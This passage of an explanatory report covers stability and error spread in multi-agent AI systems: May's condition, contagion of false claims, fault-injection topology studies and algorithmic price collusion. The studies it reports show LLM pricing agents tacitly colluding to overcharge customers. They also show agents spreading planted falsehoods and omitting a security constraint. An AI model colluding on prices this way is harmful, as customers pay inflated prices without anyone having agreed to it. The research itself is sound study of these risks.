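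The arbiter's success does not show that timing was the cause either. It enforced an eight-second wait between changes to the same setting, which was longer than the delay, but this rule accounted for only 11 of the arbiter's 548 rejections. The other 537 proposals failed a simpler check, which required the total to cover the capacity already promised to users.

### Random networks and May's condition

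In most groups, agents differ in how strongly they react, and each influences only some of the others. In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May derived a condition for the stability of such networks. His subject was species in an ecosystem, but the mathematics applies to other systems close to a balance. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, set out his assumptions:

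- Each of n species would return to its balance at a rate of 1 if nothing else affected it.
- Any species affects any other with probability C.
- The strength of each effect is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

If n is large, the network is almost certainly stable when

σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is greater than 1.

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each species receives about nC effects, some pushing up and some pushing down, and their sum is typically about σ√(nC). The network is stable as long as this sum is weaker than each species' own tendency to return to its balance. The price agents all push in the same direction, so their effects add up in full. If the number of agents quadruples, the combined effect doubles in May's network but quadruples in the price example.

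Suppose C is 0.1 and σ is 0.5. With 30 species, σ√(nC) is 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, and the network is stable. With 100 species, it is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and the network is unstable. The value first exceeds the stability threshold of 1 at 41 species.

Allesina and Tang then changed how the effects pair up. In a predator–prey pair, more prey means more predators, but more predators means less prey. These effects have opposite signs, so they create negative feedback. With the same C and σ, a network made up only of such pairs becomes unstable at 303 species. If both effects in each pair have the same sign, which creates positive feedback, the network becomes unstable at 15. The limit therefore differs by a factor of about 20, but a network can still be unstable even if every pair has negative feedback.

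May's condition covers only small disturbances near equilibrium, leaves out delay, and assumes random links, so it doesn't set a limit on how many agents a company can safely connect. Jacquet et al. (2016) contrast May's prediction with the complex ecosystems common in nature, such as tropical forests and coral reefs. Developers of agent systems don't choose links at random, and agents that run on the same model may push in the same direction much more often than May's assumptions allow.

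### When the deviation is a false claim

The same reasoning applies if agents pass on errors instead of moving a price. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the errors of N agents as a list with one number per agent. Each round multiplies this list by a matrix and adds new errors. Each entry in the matrix measures how much one agent's errors add to another's. The spectral radius of the matrix replaces the size of g. It is the factor by which the most persistent pattern of errors grows or shrinks per round in the long run. If it is below 1, old errors die out.

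Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapt a model of infectious disease to a single false claim. At any time, each agent is in one of four states:

- **Susceptible:** the claim is not in the text the agent is working with, and neither is a correction.
- **Exposed:** the agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- **Infectious:** the agent uses the claim or passes it on as true.
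- **Corrected:** the agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent may adopt the claim or reject it. An infectious agent may later receive a correction. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the evidence, for example when the evidence drops out of the text available to the model.

The reproduction factor, R_err, measures how many other agents one infectious agent will infect on average while the claim is still rare. For a network in which all agents are alike and each has k links, Niu and colleagues give a simple formula:

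R_err = q·τ·k

Here q is the susceptibility, the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and τ is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes each neighbour before it stops spreading the claim. In a network with unequal agents, R_err is again a spectral radius. The claim dies out if R_err is below 1 and initially spreads if R_err is above 1. The spread is a positive feedback because each agent that repeats the claim can lead others to adopt it, but below the threshold agents drop the claim faster than others take it up.

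### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for safety

Removing links lowers R_err, but it also leaves agents with fewer answers to compare. Niu and colleagues calculate how many links each agent needs if it takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. They assume 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, independently of the others. Each agent then needs at least 16 links for its majority vote to be right at least 90% of the time.

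If the average exposure per link, τ, is 0.12, the two requirements can conflict:

| Susceptibility q | R_err at 16 links | R_err at 30 links | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.40 | None |

Niu and colleagues prove that rearranging the links cannot help in the last case, because R_err is at least 16·q·τ in any network where every agent has at least 16 links. The designer would have to make agents less gullible, correct them sooner or accept a less reliable majority.

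The vote also depends on the agents making independent errors. If they share a model and make the same mistakes, extra links improve accuracy less and 16 may not be enough, but the danger from contagion would remain.

Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a claim among 32 agents 500 times for each setting and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents became infectious. With a susceptibility of 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links, where R_err was 0.64, and in 19.6% of runs with 30 links, where R_err was 1.2. The threshold is less sharp in a small group than in the formula, because some runs below it had outbreaks and most runs above it did not.

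These results assume that an agent with more links sends more messages in total, as it would if it posted every message to everyone it could reach. If each agent instead sends a fixed number of messages, b, divided among its k links, each link carries b/k messages. The number of links then cancels out, leaving R_err = q·b. For example, an agent that sends ten messages can send two to each of five neighbours or one to each of ten, and the expected number of new infections at the start is the same.

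In the simulations with a budget of 1.8 and a susceptibility of 2/3, R_err was 1.2 at every density. Density still affected how far a claim eventually spread, and the probability of an outbreak ranged from 0.158 to 0.282. A fixed budget would also help in the price example. If the agents split a total correction of 80% between them, g would be 0.2 however many took part. Two networks with identical links can thus differ in stability because their agents have different limits on how much they may send or trade.

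### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on the model grok-4.3. Each agent was linked to two others in a ring, four others in a denser network, or all five others in a complete network. In each of 36 invented tasks, the experimenters planted a false answer with one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

The mean number of neighbours who adopted the wrong answer was 0.667 with two links, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five, or a third of the neighbours in each network. More links spread the error further only because they exposed more agents to it.

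The experiment's design largely determined this result. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while the false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed whichever had the higher stated reliability. Only two of the six private sources were rated below the false report, so on average one neighbour in three accepted the false report. The test shows that the model followed instructions about reliability, but it provides little evidence about how readily agents pick up one another's mistakes in ordinary work.

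In 12 of the tasks, Niu and colleagues let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in each of the two denser networks. The test was too small to show whether an intermediate number of links is best, and it did not measure whether extra links made the agents more accurate.

A threshold can also miss errors that accumulate without multiplying. Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and each adds an independent random error with a typical size of 1. The final result is typically off by √10, or about 3.2, although no single error grew. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found this pattern when it compared a chain, a star and a mesh. The chain produced the largest error, even though it had the smallest spectral radius and so should have been the most stable.

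### What remains of the stability premise

The second premise of the Fraunhofer argument is that the kind of feedback determines whether emergent behaviour is stable. This is wrong if "kind" means only whether the feedback is positive or negative, because stability also depends on the strength of the reactions, their delay, the number of agents and whether they act together. The premise may still hold if "kind" also includes strength, speed and timing, which are themselves parts of the interaction structure. An analyst would need figures for all three to apply this broader version. For language-model agents, the analyst would also need to know which model each agent runs on and how the software describes the other agents to it.

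## Can stable behaviour be harmful and unstable behaviour harmless?

Knowing whether a group of agents' behaviour will settle is not always enough to tell whether it will be harmful. The Fraunhofer argument treats behaviour that settles as safe and behaviour that runs away as usually harmful, but there are exceptions to both. Pricing algorithms can settle on prices that overcharge every customer, and a cartel's customers gain when it collapses. Part of the difficulty is that "stable" has several meanings.

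### Three meanings of "stable"

In the mathematics of feedback, a state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. Engineers and ecologists often also want to know whether the system would return after a large shock. In everyday speech, a "stable" economy or home is one in good condition, but neither of the technical properties shows whether a state is harmful.

A simple model separates the three. Suppose a large population of agents uses two names, A and B, for the same thing. In each round, every agent looks at three others at random and takes the name that most of them use. If p is the share of agents that use A, the chance that all three use A is p³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p). The share in the next round is the sum of the two:

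p(t+1) = 3p(t)² − 2p(t)³

An even split lasts only if nothing disturbs it. If A starts with 55%, its share in the following rounds is 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98%. Once everybody uses A, the population resists change. If 5% of the agents switch to B, fewer than 1% use it a round later. A recovers even if 40% switch, but if 60% switch, B takes over and becomes just as stable. The formula doesn't depend on what A means, so A would be equally stable if it were an insult.

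This population has one unstable state and two stable ones, all with the same agents, links and rule. Stability is therefore a property of a state, and one interaction structure can have several states. The same reinforcing feedback makes the even split unstable and unanimity stable.

The result is a lock-in, a state that the system's own feedback makes hard to leave. Fromm lists lock-in under unstable emergence and gives VHS video tapes and the QWERTY keyboard as examples. In both cases, a small early lead grew until one product dominated the market. "Unstable" describes this period of competition well, but not the decades afterwards, when nearly everyone used the same keyboard layout.

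The table below uses "stable" in the first sense, a return after a small push.

| | Harmful | Harmless or useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Pricing algorithms that return to inflated prices; a wrong "high risk" label that every office accepts | A market that returns to a competitive price; a shared name for a thing |
| **Unstable** | A spiral of wages and prices; a bank run | A fad; the growth of a technology cluster; a price war that ends a cartel |

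The Fraunhofer claim fits the wage-price spiral, another of Fromm's examples. Higher wages raise the price of goods, and higher prices lead workers to ask for higher wages. If each side fully matches the other's 10% rise, seven rounds nearly double all prices, and savings lose almost half their value. If firms pass on only 60% of each wage rise, the price increases shrink to 6%, 3.6% and 2.2%, and prices settle roughly 15% higher. The feedback reinforces the rise in both cases, but prices keep rising without limit only in the first.

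### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that competing firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The best-known experiment on algorithms that do this is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two algorithms sold similar products in a simulated market, and in each round they simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. The prices ranged from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, the price that would maximise the two firms' joint profit. Competition would put prices about 47% above cost, and full collusion would produce about twice that markup.

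Each algorithm remembered only the last pair of prices, so it could find itself in 15 × 15, or 225, situations. It kept a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 scores in all. After each round it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight of future profits. This method is called Q-learning. The algorithms began with random prices and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest score. They had no instructions to collude, no means of communication and no prior knowledge of the market.

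Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for the competitive level to 100% for the monopoly level. In a representative experiment of 1,000 sessions, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues tested this by removing the conditions that make collusion worthwhile, and found that the algorithms could evidently learn to set low prices. With δ lowered to 0.35, so that the algorithms gave little weight to later profits, the average fell to 16%. Algorithms without any memory of past prices also came close to competitive pricing.

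To test stability directly, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had finished learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The price war cost the algorithm that was forced to cut first 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

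The high prices also persisted after larger disturbances. In 92% of sessions, the algorithms returned to their long-run prices from all 225 possible starting points. The collusion was therefore stable in both technical senses, even though customers kept overpaying.

After a small price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further, so the deviation grew before it disappeared. Someone who watched only that first round could easily mistake the reaction for positive feedback and expect prices to collapse. Calvano and colleagues regard the extra drop as evidence of punishment, because prices that were merely returning to their stable level would not be expected to fall further first.

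This harm is not necessarily systemic. An inflated price for one brand of headphones is not a systemic risk by any of the usual definitions. An inflated electricity price, however, affects every household and factory, and could qualify under the broad Fraunhofer definition as serious damage to a social good.

### Language models reach high prices faster, but not everywhere

With typical settings, the Q-learning algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to finish learning. Few firms would tolerate so much random pricing, which was one reason to doubt that these results mattered in practice, but language models don't need this training.

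In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used almost the same market but gave each firm an agent based on GPT-4. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Within 300 rounds, prices were above the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. One version told agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. An auditor reading the first version would find nothing about rivals or keeping prices up.

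To find out why agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run. Agents also responded to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, though these cuts faded over several rounds. The main simulations were run in the winter of 2023–24, but agents using the much newer GPT-5.2 also set high prices.

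The products in these experiments differ slightly, so a firm that charges more keeps some customers. When products are identical, the cheapest seller gets every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first ran seven standard learning algorithms against one another in this second kind of market. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, though some took millions of rounds.

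Language-model agents that set a new price every round, with access to the full history of both firms' prices, could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and set probabilities that a program used to draw prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. How a firm connects the model to the market can therefore determine whether its customers overpay.

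When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agents, prices in some markets never settled. One agent held its price near the ceiling, and the other learned to stay just below it and take the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly dropped its price to win customers back, then returned to the top. Both agents' prices could stay above cost throughout. This pattern doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table, because the prices keep moving while the overcharging persists.

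Other recent work suggests that collusion depends on the agents being alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical language-model agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding more language-model competitors broke up the collusion, and so did pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm. Differences in model size instead supported collusion, because one agent began to lead and the other to follow.

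These results partly conflict with the earlier ones. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion among four firms, and when one firm's costs were half the other's, the profit measure fell only from 85% to 76%. Fish and colleagues also report high prices when firms use different pricing agents. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Keppo and colleagues also compare markets with different participants rather than introducing a different kind of agent into a market where collusion is already established, so their findings are better evidence of where collusion can arise than of how long it lasts.

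### Why the Fraunhofer study calls collusion unstable

Darius and colleagues classify tacit collusion, like herding, as unstable emergence. They imagine two electricity traders whose algorithms monitor each other. Trader A raises its price slightly. B's algorithm detects that it can raise its own price without losing market share, and does so. Because the first increase was profitable, A's algorithm tries another.

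This climb is the best argument for their classification. When A raises its price, B raises its own, which leads A to raise its price again. Both links are positive, so the loop reinforces itself. A small rise from the competitive price therefore grows instead of dying out, so the competitive price has become unstable by the first definition.

Prices cannot climb for ever, because above a certain price customers leave and profits fall. Darius and colleagues call the end states "equilibria", but add that small disturbances in market conditions can destabilise them. The simulations by Calvano and colleagues give little support to that claim. When demand varied at random from round to round, the profit measure fell from 85% to 80%, and stronger variation lowered it to 70%, but this noise did not prevent collusion or break it up. The algorithms had learned under these conditions, so a sudden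 change after learning might disrupt collusion more.

Darius and colleagues also cite Paudel and Das's simulation of competing electric-car charging stations, which produced values between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion. This is evidence that learning algorithms can collude in an energy market, but it doesn't show whether the collusion would withstand a disturbance.

Their classification thus describes how prices rise above the competitive level but not what happens once they are high. A regulator needs to know about both stages. A single firm that refuses to raise its price with the others might be enough to stop the rise, but once prices are high, the other algorithms may punish any firm that cuts its price.

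Darius and colleagues describe the later stage better in their account of "limit risks", the harms that appear only after a long time. There they call the harmful course "by itself stable (non-chaotic)". Limit risks include herding and the decline in quality when models train on one another's output, both of which they elsewhere class as unstable. Both labels can be correct if "unstable" refers to the departure from the old state and "stable" to the path that follows. Collusion would fit the definition of a limit risk well, but they list it among the risks of coalition-building.

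### How agents settle on a convention

Prices can be compared with a competitive level, but many other things that agents might agree on have no right answer, such as which of several equivalent labels to use. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form such conventions without anyone in charge.

The basic population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each step, two random agents each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Populations of all four models still agreed on a single name, and three of the four took about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. Once a population had agreed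 on a name, it kept it indefinitely.

Chance alone did not decide which name won. In one test with only two letters, Q and M, agents with no history running on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time, yet the populations favoured M. The preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next in 85% of cases. After the same failures in the reverse order, it chose Q in only 45%. Testing agents before they had any history would not have revealed the preference.

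Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the rival name. The whole population switched only when there were enough of them. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population already used. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

A convention that looks settled may therefore be almost impossible to overturn, or a single stubborn agent may be able to overturn it. Agents were paired at random in every population, so who met whom cannot explain the difference. The models are several generations old, and the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. Real agents also rarely meet completely at random.

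Agreement on a letter harms nobody and helps agents work together. Darius and colleagues, however, cite the experiment as evidence that a small malicious group could steer a large population. The danger depends on what the convention is about. If the agents were classifying benefit claimants instead of naming objects, a mistaken convention would persist in the same way.

### When a wrong label becomes a norm

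Darius and colleagues explore this possibility in their welfare scenario. Public offices use agents to check claims, pay benefits and look for fraud, and citizens use their own agents to apply. One office's agent wrongly rates an applicant as "high risk", perhaps because it has learned to associate a postcode with fraud.

Other offices then receive the rating without the data behind it, and their agents treat it as a fact about the person, like age or address. Because these agents use similar data and scoring methods, they often reach the same conclusion on their own. Each office takes the others' agreement as confirmation, although all of them may be repeating the same mistake. Busy human supervisors have little reason to challenge a result that every system agrees on.

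The label also changes which evidence is collected. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts, and an office can check 100 claims a year. It starts by checking 60 in the first district, where it finds three cases of fraud, and 40 in the second, where it finds two. If it then moves all its checks to the first district because it found more cases there, the next year it finds five cases in the first and none in the second. Moving ten checks back to the second district would not correct the mistaken impression that fraud is more common in the first, because those ten would find about one case every two years, while the other 90 would find four or five a year.

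This arrangement is stable in the first sense but unfair to the first district. It depends on the office counting only cases. If the office divided the number of cases by the number of checks, it would get 5% in both districts and have no reason to favour either.

People who expect suspicion may also stop applying for benefits. In the scenario, the administration interprets the fall in applications as a fall in need and cuts its budget. Darius and colleagues describe the result as a "new, stable social order", so by their own account the scenario is a case of stable harm. They assign the later stages to type III because several feedbacks operate at once.

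The main factual basis for the scenario is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), the Dutch fraud-detection system, which the authorities also used against tax evasion and breaches of labour rules. According to Darius and colleagues, the system did not officially process ethnicity or gender, but it used data such as place of residence, household size and benefits, which could serve as proxies for them. The authorities applied it only in poor neighbourhoods. They could pass a risk rating on to other agencies and did not tell the people concerned about it.

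The SyRI case supports the early steps of the scenario, in which a questionable rating arises, spreads and stays hidden from the person it affects. But SyRI was not a group of interacting AI agents, so it doesn't show that such agents would turn the rating into a lasting norm. That step is an inference from the SyRI case and general research on norms, such as the naming experiments.

Public resistance to SyRI disturbed an established system. Darius and colleagues welcome this kind of pressure because they doubt that a system can correct itself if it checks decisions only against its own earlier results.

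### When instability does no harm

Fromm's list of unstable emergence includes several changes that few people would want to prevent, such as a shift in a previously stable social norm and the sudden spread of social unrest. Fromm's example of unrest is East Germany, where protest encouraged further protest in 1989 and a dictatorship fell. The change was unstable in the technical sense, but whether it was harmful depends on one's view of the state that collapsed.

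Fads are usually harmless because people stake little on them and few others depend on the outcome. Imitation drives a craze for a toy in much the same way as it drives a stock-market bubble, but most people who buy the toy lose only what they paid for it, while a bubble can destroy the savings of people who never joined in.

Technology clusters are a more debatable case. Residents of a growing region may gain jobs while other regions lose them. Clusters also form slowly enough for people to retrain, build houses or move, whereas depositors in a bank run have no time to adapt.

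The breakdown of a cartel shows how instability can benefit customers. Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs 1.00 to make, and both charge 1.80. One cuts its price to 1.75 and takes every customer. The other responds by charging 1.70, and they keep undercutting each other in steps of 0.05. Each cut provokes the next, and this positive feedback moves the price further from 1.80. After 16 cuts the price reaches 1.00, where another cut would bring a loss. The cartel has collapsed, and customers pay 44% less.

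A price war that begins as a benefit could still end in harm, because firms with fixed costs can't survive for long if the price only covers the cost of each unit. Customers can buy other toys when a toy maker closes, but there could be a shortage if all the suppliers of an essential medicine closed.

Competition authorities sometimes want to make a stable state, such as collusion, unstable. Keppo and colleagues discuss limiting data-sharing and encouraging a variety of algorithms, since both could make collusion harder to sustain. A regulator whose goal was stability would reject such measures.

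### The claim as a tendency

A few counterexamples don't refute the Fraunhofer claim, because it includes the word "usually". There is also good reason to expect such a tendency, since people sign contracts, save money and build equipment on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today. A runaway change can upset these plans faster than anyone can revise them.

This reasoning assumes that the existing state is worth keeping and that the change is too fast for people to adjust. A cartel fails the first condition, and a technology cluster that grows over decades fails the second. An electricity grid meets both, because it works only within narrow limits and can fail within seconds. The tendency should therefore be strong in some domains and weak in others, which agrees with Darius and colleagues' reservation about the domain.

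Stable behaviour can be harmful, because stability preserves whatever state the agents have reached, including a bad one. It can also make the harm hard to notice. In 64% of the representative sessions that Calvano and colleagues ran, both algorithms settled on constant prices, so a supervisor who looked only for unusual price movements would have found nothing to investigate.

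## Does changing only the communication pattern change how errors spread?

To measure how much the links between agents matter, experimenters have to keep everything else the same, including the models, their instructions and the task. Few studies manage this completely. One that comes close examined lost or damaged messages and found a large difference between communication patterns.

### Damaging one message at a time

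Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, gave teams of agents 100 tasks of five kinds: shopping, site administration and forum questions on test websites, repairs to software, and office work. Each team ran on one of three language models and used one of three patterns:

- **Sequential:** a planner sends a request to a worker, which gathers evidence and hands it to a verifier. The verifier passes it to an agent that makes the decision.
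- **Flat:** the same chain, plus a direct link that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor delegates the task to a worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

A program intercepted one kind of message before the next agent read it. This was either the request for work, an observation returned by a tool or website, or the handoff of evidence. The program did not change the models or the tools. In runs without a fault, messages passed through the same program unchanged.

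The main experiment used six faults. In one, the request never arrived, and the other five affected the handoff of evidence: the message was lost, missed its deadline, was replaced by an outdated one, lacked some of its required content, or arrived with its meaning altered. In the 15,882 runs where the fault took effect as planned, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

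The gap between flat and sequential teams is about 50 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also report a much smaller improvement, of 17.6 to 29.5 points, when they compare matched runs and leave out one of the five kinds of task at a time. The two results cannot come from the same runs, because if the improvement stays within that range whichever kind of task is left out, the improvement across all five kinds must also fall within it.

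The smaller figures fit another set of runs, in which only two of the five faults affected the handoff:

| Fault | Gain from switching from sequential to flat |
|---|---|
| Lost request | No more than 0.5 points either way |
| Lost observation | No more than 0.7 points either way |
| Altered observation | No more than 0.3 points either way |
| Lost evidence | 66.5 points |
| Altered evidence | 42.3 points |

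If all five faults count equally, the average gain is about 22 points. The main experiment produced a larger gap because five of its six faults hit the one place where the flat pattern helps. Both averages depend on where the experimenters placed the faults, so neither measures the benefit of a flat team in general.

### A second path for the evidence

The direct link runs from the worker to the deciding agent, which explains the results in the table. If the handoff to the verifier fails, the worker's evidence can still reach the deciding agent through the direct link. If the request fails, the worker has no evidence to send by either route. If the worker receives a false observation, it sends the same error by both routes.

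Sequential and hierarchical teams look different on a diagram, but each has only one path for the evidence, so they did almost equally badly.

The experiment partly guaranteed the flat pattern's success, because the direct link always carried the unaltered evidence. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a small follow-up with 18 runs per condition. Flat teams succeeded in all 18 runs when the program altered only the first handoff, and in none when it altered the evidence on every path. A network failure that cut both links at once would presumably have the same effect.

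Agents can also recover lost information if they get another chance to collect it. In site administration, they queried the website repeatedly. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost an observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the same teams lost the evidence after they had finished querying, none succeeded.

Switching models helped much less than adding the link. In the 1,408 faulted cases shared by all the teams, changing to the flat pattern fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while changing the model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5%. This is unsurprising when messages are lost, because even a capable model can't use evidence it never receives. The result doesn't show that the communication pattern matters more than the model for other kinds of error.

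A pattern's name doesn't reliably predict these effects. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that one faulty agent reduced performance least in hierarchical systems, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat systems and 23.7% in linear ones. But the agent at the top of these hierarchies saw several versions of an answer, while the supervisor in the newer study depended on a single worker. The six existing systems that Huang and colleagues compared also differed in their roles and prompts, not only in how their agents were linked.

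### Failures without a warning

A lost message often causes a visible problem, such as an agent waiting until it times out, but a damaged message may not. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues without any immediate warning and then fails. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by missing content were silent, while none of those caused by lost or late evidence were.

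In one forum task, the evidence arrived without three required fields, but the message was still readable and the verifier accepted it. The team gave the expected answer, yet the run counted as a failure because its evidence was incomplete. A "failure" in this study therefore doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

In matched runs with complete records, the direct link cut the total failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1% but barely reduced the rate of silent failures, from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures rose from less than a fifth of all failures to just over half. An operator who counted error messages would see a large improvement, although nearly as many runs as before went wrong without a warning.

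The damage also varied with how a task used the evidence. In flat teams, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. When content was missing, 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repairs failed.

### Which failures vary with the links

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) examines four problems that can occur even when every message arrives. The researchers wrote 900 tasks in software and data engineering for teams of two to six agents, and ran them with four fairly small models. The communication patterns were a chain, a branching tree, a pattern in which several agents report to one that merges their work, a fully connected team, and a mixed group of other networks.

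They planted something different to test for each problem:

- **Lost information:** they gave one agent an exact identifier, such as the name of a required data source, and measured how far through the team it travelled.
- **False beliefs:** they gave one agent a false fact and counted how many responses from the others treated it as true.
- **Broken rules:** they gave an agent a firm rule and had the others encourage it to break the rule.
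- **Leaks:** they put private identifiers in one task and checked whether they appeared in the next.

The communication pattern had a statistically clear effect on how much information was lost and how much leaked in all four models. Leaks were most common in trees, where 6% to 12% of the private identifiers leaked, and almost absent in chains. Rule-breaking varied with the pattern in two models, and the spread of false beliefs varied with it in only one, Llama 3.1 8B.

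The averages across the four models nevertheless show some similarity between the movement of useful information and that of false beliefs:

| Pattern | Distance the identifier travelled, as a share of the maximum | Responses that accepted the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 32% |
| Mixed networks | 95% | 26% |
| Chain | 76% | 29% |
| Tree | 73% | 23% |
| Merging | 54% | 16% |

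Direct links preserve information because it passes through fewer agents. In a chain, each agent has to repeat the identifier before the next can see it. GPT-4.1 mini dropped it 16% of the time, and at that rate only about half of all identifiers would survive four steps. In a fully connected team, every agent can receive the identifier straight from the source. Mazumder and colleagues attribute the perfect score to these shorter routes rather than better reasoning. False facts can also spread through direct links.

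The merging pattern loses information differently. An agent that combines several reports may leave out something only one of them contains. This happened in 47 of the 90 cases in which an identifier failed to get all the way through. In one case, an agent received a "Critical Security Constraint" that software images must come from an approved private registry, but it wrote a complete deployment file without that restriction.

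Merging teams also had the lowest rate of false beliefs in all four models, though in three of them the differences could be due to chance. This may be because an agent that drops what only one colleague reports will drop a falsehood as readily as a safety rule.

These comparisons do not hold the task completely fixed either. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular pattern, because using it with another pattern could create an unrealistic mismatch. They balanced task subject and complexity across the patterns, but no task ran under all five, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

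### Lost messages and false messages

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the links more directly. They gave six agents multiple-choice questions and removed links at random until a fully connected team had become a chain. If the team had answered a question correctly, they forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and if it had answered incorrectly, they gave one agent the right answer. Each time, they checked whether the team's final answer changed.

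In this test, the links that spread errors also spread correct answers. A planted error had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the fully connected team, while a planted correct answer had 10.5% more effect in the fully connected team. Teams with a moderate number of links answered most accurately. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

This seems to conflict with the benefit of the extra link in Zhou and colleagues' flat teams. A simple calculation shows why both results can be right. Suppose a message can take n separate paths, and each path fails independently with probability p. The chance that at least one copy arrives is

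1 − pⁿ

If each path independently fails 20% of the time, a message arrives 80% of the time with one path and 96% of the time with two, whether the message is true or false.

The effect of adding links depends on where the error begins. A second link can deliver another copy of a true message that the first link loses, but if the sender is wrong, it makes the error more likely to arrive, and the matching copies may look like confirmation. This is consistent with the grok-4.3 test by Niu and colleagues, in which extra links exposed more agents to a false claim but did not change each exposed agent's chance of accepting it.

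An altered message is an intermediate case. The flat pattern still helps, because the direct link carries the original, but the deciding agent has two conflicting versions and may choose the wrong one. That is probably why the gain was smaller for altered evidence (42 points) than for lost evidence (66 points).

Correcting an error at the source requires an independent source, because another copy would contain the same error. In a follow-up on forum tasks, Zhou and colleagues had agents check the evidence and fetch it again from the website if it looked wrong. Success with altered evidence rose from 33.3% to 77.8%, matching the rate in runs without a fault. Fetching the evidence again would not help if the website itself were wrong.

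### When the pattern makes little difference

Some errors reach most agents whatever the pattern. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in teams whose agents repeatedly reused one another's output. By the end, it had reached 100% of agents in a star, 98% in a mesh, 92% in a layered chain and 82% in a layered team that also had sideways links, so more links did not always mean more spread. The pattern affected speed more clearly, and the statement spread faster around a hub than in the mesh.

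Dhayalkar (2026) goes further in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. In the standard theory of group opinion, each agent moves towards the average of its neighbours' opinions. If the network is balanced, the group's average never changes, and the links determine how quickly all agents reach it.

Dhayalkar tested the assumption that agents average their opinions by measuring how strongly an agent built on one of eight small open models believed a claim before and after it read another agent's opinion. Across 73,080 exchanges, the agents often did not average. Some became more confident than either agent had been at the start, and some moved away from the other's opinion. The wording of the message also changed its effect.

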